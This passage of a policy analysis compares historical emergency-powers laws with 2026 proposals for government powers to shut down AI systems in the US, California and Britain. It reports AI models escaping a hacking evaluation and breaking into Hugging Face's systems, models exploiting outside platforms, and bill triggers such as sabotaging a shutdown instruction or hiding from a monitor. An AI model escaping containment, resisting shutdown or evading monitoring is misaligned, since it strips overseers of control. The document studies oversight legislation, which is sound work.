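The government introduced its bill in June 1987. Derek Blackburn, of the left-wing New Democratic Party, told the House that lawyers, civil libertarians and ethnic organizations, the groups the government had hoped to please, were shocked by how much the bill threatened civil liberties. Brian Mulroney's Conservatives had a large enough majority to pass the bill unchanged, but the defense minister, Perrin Beatty, accepted dozens of amendments. Speakers in the debates credited Blackburn with anywhere from 30 to 48 of them.

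The most important change replaced the cabinet's "opinion" that an emergency existed with a requirement for "reasonable grounds", which courts could review. Other changes let either chamber revoke an emergency declaration and required an inquiry after each emergency. The act bars the government from interning people because of their race or ethnic origin and from using its natural-disaster powers to end strikes. Declarations lapse after 30 to 120 days, depending on the type of emergency, unless the government renews them with Parliament's approval.

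The Parliament of Canada's record for 27 April 1988 shows all three parties supporting the bill, which passed without a recorded vote. The Senate added a ban on using the act for conscription, and the bill became law on 21 July. The government did not need extra votes, but these safeguards turned a potentially bitter fight into an agreed bill that passed in 13 months.

Critics quoted by Niemczak and Rosen thought the parliamentary checks were illusory because a majority government can usually win any vote on an emergency it declares. The first use of Canada's Emergencies Act gives their view some support. In February 2022, Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency over the truckers' "Freedom Convoy" protests and ended it nine days later. The mandatory inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal test, but a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had not.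 A review of an AI shutdown order could also come long after the order had ended, although a company would at least know that an official might have to defend the order in court.

Canada passed the Emergencies Act without a new disaster, but the act is an imperfect precedent for creating a power. A member of Parliament who thought emergencies unlikely could support it because it reduced what the government could do, whereas there is no general AI shutdown power for Congress to cut back.

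### Britain legislates in a week, then in 17 months

Parliament passed Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920 while a crisis was developing. Coal miners were on strike and railway workers were threatening to join them when ministers presented the bill on 22 October. Three days later, the Commons approved its general principle at second reading by 257 votes to 65 (The Spectator, 1920). The bill became law on 29 October.

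Few opponents disputed that a national strike could cut off food and fuel. The former prime minister H. H. Asquith and several Labour members said the timing was provocative, and the Conservative Lord Robert Cecil thought the bill desirable but wanted to wait a week. Andrew Bonar Law, who led the Commons for the government, insisted that the bill could not apply to an ordinary dispute over pay (Hansard's *Emergency Powers Bill*). Ministers accepted Cecil's amendment limiting each proclamation to a month, after which they would have to consult Parliament again. The act also forbade regulations that made it a crime to strike.

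The time limit was binding but easy to satisfy. In 1926, another coal dispute led to a general strike and continued for months afterward, and the government renewed its powers every month. TIME's *The Commons* describes Parliament meeting to extend them for the sixth time. A majority that supports the government's handling of a crisis is unlikely to end its powers before the crisis is over. In 1964 Parliament widened the trigger, which had covered only deliberate human action, to include natural events.

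The government replaced this act after several smaller emergencies. In September 2000 protesters against fuel taxes blockaded refineries and left much of the country short of petrol within days. Severe floods followed that autumn, and foot-and-mouth disease led to the slaughter of millions of farm animals in 2001. These events embarrassed ministers and exposed poor planning, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made terrorism a more urgent concern. The government published a draft Civil Contingencies Bill in June 2003, in the same week that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned that an al-Qaeda attack was "only a matter of time".

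Publishing a draft let a committee of both chambers criticize it before ministers had publicly committed to the details. The committee warned that a government might use emergency powers to protect itself against its own citizens. Ministers revised the bill in January 2004, and the committee's chair, Lewis Moonie, called the changes "better than I feared and as much as I'd hoped for". The civil-liberties group Statewatch disagreed in a response titled *UK Civil Contingencies Bill revised and just as dangerous as before*.

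The bill became law in November 2004, 17 months after the draft. It lets ministers make emergency regulations only if existing law is inadequate and there is no time to pass a new one, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The law came after fuel shortages and floods in Britain but eight months before the London bombings, so whether it passed before a disaster depends on the emergency.

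In 2020 ministers chose to pass the Coronavirus Act instead of using these powers, partly because they had time to legislate. A standby power with strict enough conditions may go unused even in a serious emergency, which would reassure legislators who fear misuse more than those who expect a real AI emergency.

### Strikes, safeguards and AI

All three countries protected strikes in some way, because unions were the best-organized group with something to lose. This gave legislators close to the unions a reason to vote yes, even though the German union confederation opposed the law to the end. It also left most of each law intact, since strikes were only one possible cause of an emergency. The best-organized opponents of an AI shutdown law are the companies it would cover, and exempting their activities would leave little of the law. Sponsors would have to offer them something else, such as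 the protection from lawsuits in the US grid law.

Germany's situation was the closest to that of the US Senate, because the government needed votes from beyond its own party. But the SPD joined the government before the law passed, which gave its leaders a stake in the law's success. American parties rarely share power like this. Britain and Canada better show what a parliamentary majority can do when ministers want a law, as British ministers appear to in the 2026 debate over AI.

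The larger difference, as with US civil defense, is that legislators already believed in the danger. West German deputies had lived through a war and the collapse of a democracy, Canadian members had seen a kidnapping crisis, and British members had seen strikes and floods. They argued about how far to trust a government in an emergency, and each safeguard addressed part of that argument. Safeguards such as time limits and court review would not persuade a member of Congress that an AI system could escape control.

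Safeguards may still win over doubters who mainly fear misuse, but they would have less effect on members who see no problem to solve. Those members would gain nothing from a better-drafted bill and have no reason to bargain over it.

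## AI shutdown bills in Congress and California

In the summer of 2026, two events gave sponsors of AI shutdown laws examples to cite to colleagues who saw no problem to solve. In June, the Commerce Department took an AI company's newest models offline. This mainly helped the sponsors' legal argument, because the department had to stretch a trade statute to issue the order. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems, which was evidence of the danger itself.

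### The June order against Anthropic

In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

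Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department probably sent what officials call an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it was less clear that it could lawfully use one for a chatbot. Export controls can plainly cover a model's weights, but people who use a hosted model never receive the weights. In January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also questions the department's legal theories and notes that the letter restricted the models themselves without naming any dangerous output.

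The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. According to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration had first asked the company to hold back the models, and the company refused. Supporters of a statute can cite that refusal as proof that voluntary requests are not enough.

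Among members who doubt the danger, the order probably did more to raise fears of misuse. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, asks whether the government now has a kill switch over American AI companies whenever someone finds a software flaw.

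A member of Congress who fears misuse might still vote for a law that limited a power officials had already used, as West Germany's emergency law did with the Allies' reserved rights. The AI Kill Switch Act would not limit export controls in this way. It adds a section to the Homeland Security Act and leaves trade law unchanged, so the next administration could use either the new procedure or export controls. Sponsors could give these members a reason to vote yes by adding a clause that makes the new procedure the only lawful way to order a shutdown inside the United States.

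The order is also some evidence against the belief that nobody can stop AI, because Anthropic switched off two of the world's most capable models on a Friday evening. This shows that a cooperative company can shut down a model it runs on its own servers, but not that anyone could stop a model that resists or that someone has already copied. An article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that the shutdown angered European governments and hurt the security staff who were using the models to defend networks.

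### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. According to Roll Call, OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that measured models' hacking ability by prompting them to attempt advanced attacks. The models were supposed to stay inside the test environment, but they escaped.

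The incident gave sponsors a plain example of a company losing control of its system. A commentator on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, wrote in *Congress moves at tech pace* that the world had "far fewer skeptics" than a week earlier. No vote in Congress has tested that impression.

The incident is also a weaker argument for a shutdown order than for other rules. Officials cannot order a shutdown until they know whose system is misbehaving, and for several days the public did not know. The House bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident, which is too long when an attack is still under way. Testing rules or inspections would more directly address a failure that began in a laboratory.

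Advocates outside Congress seem to have drawn that conclusion. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. Their minimum demands were binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. These did not include a shutdown power, although at least three of the groups had backed the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Focusing events tend to change policy when organized specialists are already pressing for a remedy, but many of the specialists here were pressing hardest for something other than a shutdown power.

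The situation still counts as "before any crisis," though less clearly than it did in the spring. Neither event came close to ten deaths or $100 million in damage, the House draft's threshold for harm. But *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A law passed now would follow a series of near misses, much as the grid law of 2015 followed the Metcalf attack.

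Sponsors have not settled on one argument for acting now. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the danger is "no longer theoretical". It also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praising the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, launched a separate push in September with a warning that became the headline of Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* (2026). The claims that the danger is already real and that Congress should act before a crisis are compatible, but a doubter needs to hear that something has happened, while a member who already accepts the danger needs a reason not to wait.

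### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The House bill is the only current proposal with both a shutdown power and full legal text. It would cover an AI system if training it would cost more than $100 million in computing power at market prices and the company runs the system, sells others access to it and meets the bill's revenue test. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The bill would also not cover a company that published a model's weights for anyone to download without hosting the model itself, and no one could recall the downloaded copies.

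The revenue test counts only what a company earned "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, it would exclude any model in the year of its release, when officials know least about it. Fable 5, for example, had earned nothing in 2025. A court might read the phrase to cover a company's whole line of products. The department could also change the definition, because the bill requires it to update by rule which companies and systems the law covers, within 90 days and then every year. This flexibility makes sense when the technology changes quickly, but it also means members would be voting on thresholds that a later secretary could lower.

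Mass harm, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, or a "loss-of-control scenario" would activate the power. The bill defines the last as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples are serious, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but they do not limit the definition, so a coding assistant that deleted files against instructions could arguably meet it.

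The clause, though broad for ordinary products, excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which staff deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that models moving through another company's servers were no longer being red-teamed. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have replied that the whole episode arose from such testing. The bill would give the secretary a doubtful claim to act over Hugging Face, even though its sponsors say it addresses the problems behind both summer events. It would give almost no claim to act over Fable 5, since a way around a model's safeguards is not by itself a covered incident.

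Sponsors could fix this by covering any system that escapes from a test. Companies would have little ground to object, because contained tests would remain exempt.

The response is meant to be graduated. When the department writes its rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system's output, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill would have companies prepare to take these steps when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, but the secretary could give orders only after an incident.

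An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm of the shutdown itself, for example to a hospital that depends on the model. The department has to consider damage to critical infrastructure only when it writes the general rules. After a company confirms that it has obeyed an order, officials must verify this by audit or inspection.

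Several provisions would ease the burden on companies. A minor violation would not count if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it, and the secretary would have to consider good faith when setting a fine. Information that companies submitted would be exempt from public-records laws, a protection that electricity companies also received in 2015. But the bill would not give companies immunity from lawsuits by customers harmed by a shutdown. A company could ask the appeals court to review an order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, so a model could stay offline for months before the court decided.

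### Other bills in Congress

On 19 November Beyer, Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to write safety plans, report incidents and be more open, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, that wording would let officials act on a danger before any harm occurs, but it leaves more to their judgment, which matters to members who fear misuse.

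The emergency power would be part of a law that also imposes everyday duties. This makes the bill more useful, because officials who already receive reports and audits will recognize an emergency sooner. But it gives the doubtful member in the earlier example, who supported a standby power and opposed everyday rules, a reason to vote no. In the announcement, Maloy's comment is about clear rules, outside checks and room for states to set their own safeguards, and only Jacobs mentions the emergency power. A press quotation is slight evidence, but it suggests that Maloy, the Republican sponsor, did not consider the shutdown power the bill's best selling point in Utah.

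Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text and working with the relevant committees. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so the outline is in effect a plan for the next one.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers whose systems exceed a computing threshold to participate, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers could not put a system on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria (Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025)). This requirement would be permanent and would apply even if nothing had gone wrong.

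The program could still indirectly help Congress enact a standby power. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base regulation, and the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favorable analysis from the institute where Barnett works, notes that the department would also study whether AI could reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. The department's recommendations could include nationalization. A formal government finding that a model is dangerous would make a later "no" vote on a shutdown power much harder to defend. But members who doubt the danger would first have to vote for a compulsory program to measure it.

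A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar goes further, banning artificial superintelligence and temporarily pausing the development of advanced AI. Members who doubt the danger have no reason to support a bill that would stop an industry's work immediately. The bill may help the AI Kill Switch Act by making it look moderate, but it may also persuade opponents that a shutdown power is a first step toward broader restrictions. Some supporters encourage that reading. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, endorsed the House bill as "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed to prevent human extinction.

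The FRONTIER Act, a slimmed-down version of the Great American AI Act, also contains an emergency authority, but the main dispute over both bills is about preempting state laws.

### California's plan

California may act before Congress does. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws and asked how companies and the state could ensure that a dangerous model can be shut down. The state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the emergency services office. Under its proposals, companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and use, and gain the power to cap recursive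 self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The governor's summary does not define an emergency or name the official who would declare one. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published on a commercial site for risk managers, makes the same criticism of the phrase "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act. The state's full report may answer more of these questions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

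Newsom leaves office in early January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat, has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations that month, and said companies must earn trust through "verification, not pinky promises". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies, urged the governor to act sooner by calling a special session or using existing powers. Its concern about timing is understandable because most California laws passed in 2027 will not take effect until January 2028. A bill can take effect at once if two-thirds of each chamber agree.

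Party politics are much less of an obstacle in Sacramento than in Washington. Democrats have long held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, an ordinary bill needs only a simple majority, and the minority cannot filibuster. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. If a governor asks for such a law, another veto is much less likely.

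A California shutdown order would affect users well beyond the state. Several leading developers are headquartered there, and the June episode showed that a restriction aimed at some users can cut off everyone. Members of Congress from other states may not want a California official to hold that power. Some might respond by supporting a federal shutdown law, and others by trying to block California's.

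### Where the proposals stand

The table includes Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act for comparison, since newspapers also call it a kill switch bill.

| Proposal | Government power | Trigger | Sponsors | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | One of four kinds of incident, after it occurs | Lieu (D); one cosponsor at introduction, Moran (R) | In House committee, no vote |
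| SAFE AI Act | Stop dangerous models | "Serious and immediate danger" | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Outline only, so no committee or cosponsors yet |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Keep untested systems off the market | None; always in force | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced development | None; always in force | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Introduced, not enacted |
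| AI Emergency Button Act | None; developers must install a shutdown mechanism | None | Kennedy (R) | One senator blocked quick passage in September |
| California recommendations | Order an immediate shutdown | "Emergency" | Newsom (D); Becerra (D) promises to pursue them | No bill yet |

Three of the five federal proposals have sponsors from both parties. But the two that include a shutdown power both come from the House, and the obstacle that Krehbiel's theory emphasizes is in the Senate. No senator has yet voted on giving an official the power to shut down an AI system.

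### Who, what and when

In the article quoted in the opening section, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier ask who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The House bill answers all three questions, but each answer is open to criticism.

The bill's weakest point politically is its choice of decision-maker. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, and would then hear the company's first appeal. Rozenshtein objected that officials had issued the June order without a public standard on contested technical facts, and he wants Congress to provide meaningful standards and a defined process. He also cites an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published days before the order, arguing that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection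 against political favoritism. The House bill provides a process but no outside assessment. An independent panel that had to confirm an order within a few days would address both men's concerns, and might win votes from members who distrust whichever administration is in power.

The scope of an order worries people who use AI as much as those who sell it. Many businesses build their services on a few companies' models, and shutting down one model could interrupt thousands of services whose operators had done nothing wrong. The bill already requires the department to consider moving essential customers to an older model first, and making that step mandatory would help. Arranging it would take time, which is a good argument for preparing before an emergency.

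The hardest question is when officials should be able to order a shutdown. Letting them act on predicted harm, rather than waiting for deaths, makes it more likely that an order comes in time but also exposes companies to more mistaken orders. Anthropic has proposed a compromise in a draft bill that leaked in October, under which the government could block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). The harm would have to be much larger than under the House bill, but apparently it would not have to happen first. That is probably the better trade for preventing a catastrophe, since a forecast of ten deaths is a poor reason to shut down a system that millions use, and waiting for a billion-dollar loss would mean acting too late.

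Some critics also reject the technical kill switch. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that building one in would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The concern has some merit, because an intruder could try to use any remote off switch. But companies that host their models can already cut off access, so the bill would add little new risk for them.

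Sponsors reply that people must stay in control of what they build. Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as running financial transactions or transport systems, and that the government needs a clear process for stopping a system that goes wrong. Moran calls the bill an achievable form of stewardship and says AI should keep advancing. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust AI with more important work if somebody can stop it.

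These are good arguments for requiring companies to have a switch, but much weaker ones for letting a cabinet secretary operate it, which is the part that critics such as the R Street Institute attack. The poll that the sponsors cite also asked about companies' ability to shut systems down. If the requirement on companies is popular and the government's power is contested, sponsors will come under pressure to drop that power and pass the rest, as happened with the internet bill.

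### What an introduced bill predicts

Most bills in Congress fail, whatever their merits. Members introduced about 16,000 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, and 274 of them, fewer than 2 percent, became law. In the previous Congress, 362 of roughly 15,000 became law, a little over 2 percent. Dozens of these laws only named a post office or other federal building, so the rate for disputed regulations is lower.

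These figures understate how often proposals become law, because Congress often copies one bill's text into another. The GRID Act of 2010 failed, for example, but the grid power it proposed became law through another bill. Counting provisions enacted inside larger bills would raise the success rate, perhaps to several percent, but most bills would still fail.

The AI Kill Switch Act has bipartisan sponsors, heavy press coverage and an author in the party leadership, all of which improve a bill's chances. If a typical bill has a 2 percent chance of passing, or odds of 1 to 49, and these advantages together made the odds five times better, the Act's chance would still be only about 9 percent. The fivefold improvement is a guess, but the odds would have to be 49 times better for the Act to be as likely to pass as to fail.

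The chances of the rival bills also cannot simply be added up, because lawmakers would not enact three separate shutdown powers, and a veto or a hostile committee chair could stop all of them at once. But having several groups of lawmakers write similar provisions makes it more likely that one version will be ready when there is a larger bill to attach it to.

This Congress is nearly over. In August Lieu told CNBC that "we need to get this bill across the finish line this year", according to *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). By September *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described passage of any AI safety law before the election as perhaps remote. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced more than eighteen months into a two-year Congress, so its failure to get a committee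 vote by December is little evidence of how members would have voted. A Democrat will chair the House Homeland Security Committee from January, and how the new chair handles a reintroduced bill will be much better evidence.

Congress can regulate AI when members agree about the harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including ones made with AI. It passed the House by 409 to 2 and became law four months after the Senate bill was introduced. Victims had told Congress their stories, and few members doubted that the images did damage. Members still don't agree in this way about the harm the shutdown bills address, and the number of bills introduced doesn't show how much July's break-in brought them closer to agreement.

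California is more likely than the federal government to gain a statutory power to shut down an AI system in 2027. Its legislators introduced about 2,400 bills in 2025, and Newsom signed close to 800, about a third. Many of those were routine, and AI companies will fight a shutdown bill harder than most. But the new governor's party controls the legislature, which passed a related measure in 2024, so a shutdown bill he wants probably has a better than average chance.

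## AI shutdown powers in Britain and the European Union

British MPs proposed a shutdown power about two months before the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress, and ministers rejected the proposal in September 2026. By then the European Union already had a comparable power, which its legislators had approved in 2024 as a few lines in a much larger law. They had argued mostly about other parts of the law.

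### A clause from the back benches

The British attempt began when Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, proposed adding a clause, NC12, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends cyber security rules to data centers. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system running in one.

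To use the powers, the secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped cause a breach or failure in an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defined a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The secretary could therefore have acted before anyone was hurt, but only after a breach or failure. The trigger was also narrower than the House bill's "loss-of-control scenario".

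NC12 did more than the House bill to make an order workable. Data center operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey one, keep a secure line open to ministers and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking these rules would have been a crime. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report what happened and fix the cause before restarting.

The safeguards were limited. Ministers would have had to report each order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both chambers, but neither chamber would have had to approve the order, and it would have had no expiry date. Operators could have asked the High Court to cancel the government's action or award compensation, which the House bill does not offer. But the clause guaranteed that right only when officials suspected an offense and stepped in to close premises or turn systems off. An operator that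 obeyed the first order would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

ControlAI, which also endorsed the House bill, campaigned for the clause. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the clause would help if someone were building superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. That is doubtful, because NC12 covered emergencies caused by AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it probably would not have applied to a dangerous model still in development.

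By early June, 11 MPs had added their names to Sobel's. Seven were Labour, two were Conservative, one belonged to the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one was an independent. They included John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. The group was politically broad, but even with Sobel it made up less than 2 percent of the Commons.

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June alongside dozens of other amendments. Only three amendments went to a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP, and NC12 was not among them. The government defeated all three, and the best supported lost by 246 votes to 162. MPs then passed the whole bill without a vote. Because MPs never voted on NC12, its failure is not evidence of how many of them doubted the danger.

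Several speakers in the debate mentioned kill switches, but they meant hidden controls in Chinese equipment that could let a foreign government disable British power supplies or vehicles. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, raised concerns about Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers, citing the American order that had cut off foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 four days earlier.

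### The Lords try again

The bill moved to the House of Lords, where a committee considered it on 1 and 3 September. By then OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so supporters had a better example than Sobel had in June. Peers called for a government kill switch as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that regulators had no flexible means of switching off a system that had escaped control, according to a Russian-language news report (hronika.info, 2026, *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ*).

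Clement-Jones also proposed giving the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, powers of inspection and enforcement. That would have turned the institute, which works with companies voluntarily, into a regulator. Peers do not vote in this kind of committee, so there is again no count of how many supported the proposal.

Ministers seemed open to some kind of power. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

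### Why the Cabinet Office refused

A week later, on 11 September, the Cabinet Office rejected the proposals. It said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to a model in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC as saying that the government's opposition made the legislation unlikely to pass.

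Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a similar doubt. He said that switching off access in an emergency "will do little to protect you", because superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), a story about the government's decision, took its headline from his remarks. He thought the danger was too great for a British switch to matter.

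Both objections are versions of the fatalist's objection in the earlier example of a member weighing a vote. To answer them, a supporter would have to show that a British order could stop something.

Miotti had offered an answer months earlier, arguing that a country is not sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug" on a threat within its own borders, such as criminals or hostile states using British data centers to launch cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office's argument is strong for a model running on American servers, which NC12 would not have reached in practice, but much weaker for an AI system that attacks from a data center near London or disrupts the hospitals that use it.

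The argument would also rule out a great deal of existing safety law. Britain inspects its own nuclear power stations even though an accident in another country could contaminate British farmland, as Chernobyl did in 1986. A national power that covers only part of a danger can still be worth having if it imposes little burden. How much of the danger this power would cover depends on how much advanced AI runs in British data centers, and neither side offered a figure for that.

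### The powers ministers wanted for themselves

While the government was refusing a shutdown power, it was asking Parliament for another power that could have some of the same effects. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes clauses from the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, on "vendor-related directions". They would let a secretary of state order an organization that supports essential activities to stop using, disable or remove a supplier's product. The secretary of state would have to believe that the product could create a national security risk and that the order was necessary and proportionate.

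The supplier could be based anywhere in the world. Ministers would normally consult the supplier and the organization receiving the order, but could skip this for security reasons and could require both to keep the order secret. Before using the power, ministers would need to make regulations listing the organizations it covered. In an urgent case they could make those regulations at once, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both chambers approved them.

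The clauses resemble the powers Britain took in 2021 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from telephone networks. They do not single out AI, but a minister could probably use them to make a power company disconnect an AI model. Britain could then turn off AI in the places where a failure could do the most damage, while the model's other British customers kept using it. In a wider emergency, ministers might also use the Civil Contingencies Act, although its conditions are strict.

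On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", and the Cabinet Office announced that it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. A week later ministers proposed their amendment on AI security incidents. According to Telecompaper, it was meant to help officials learn how such incidents happen and prevent repeats.

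According to Smith, a critic of the amendment, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data center could count as a "critical supplier" under the bill, even if the developer was based abroad. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and penalize it for refusing. By this account, the clause would let ministers investigate what a model can do but not order its developer to take it offline, although an inspection could give them the evidence for telling essential services to stop using the model.

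Smith complained on 24 October that ministers had introduced the amendment at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial changes, and that the following Monday would probably be the only real chance to examine it. That left Parliament a week to consider a very broad clause. Ministers promised to consult industry on the detailed rules, but Parliament can usually only accept or reject such rules, so members would have little chance to improve them.

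Two Lords committees had already objected to the bill's loose powers in July. One recommended removing a power that would have let ministers use regulations to change how much Parliament scrutinized the bill's codes of practice. The other wanted companies to be able to appeal to a tribunal against penalties.

NC12 had been public for several weeks before the Commons debated it, and it provided for reports to Parliament, drills and a role for the courts. Sobel needed such safeguards to attract supporters from other parties. Ministers with a majority could leave most of the detail until later, and so may get a broad power with fewer limits. A legislator who fears misuse might therefore prefer a carefully written shutdown clause to the government's version.

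The bill's history also suggests that backbench defeats are not always final. Former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith's amendment, which lost by 246 to 162 in June, would have stopped officials from sharing data with countries that could not guarantee a fair trial. In October ministers offered to limit such sharing to Switzerland, the European Economic Area and Britain's closest intelligence allies. NC12's supporters may have similarly influenced the October amendment, though the summer's incidents are at least as likely to explain it.

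### Britain in December

The bill was still not law at the end of November. In a statement on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promised that the government "will pass" it and would propose one more amendment, committing ministers to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which officials suspected AI tools had been used, had made that question more urgent.

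On the same day, Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", because systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. One of its aims is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". A shutdown power would have a similar purpose, but Burnham did not propose one for Britain.

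On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a broader law. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that Reynolds argued companies might respond by withholding their newest models from Britain, and that no country could pass such a law alone. Reynolds also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

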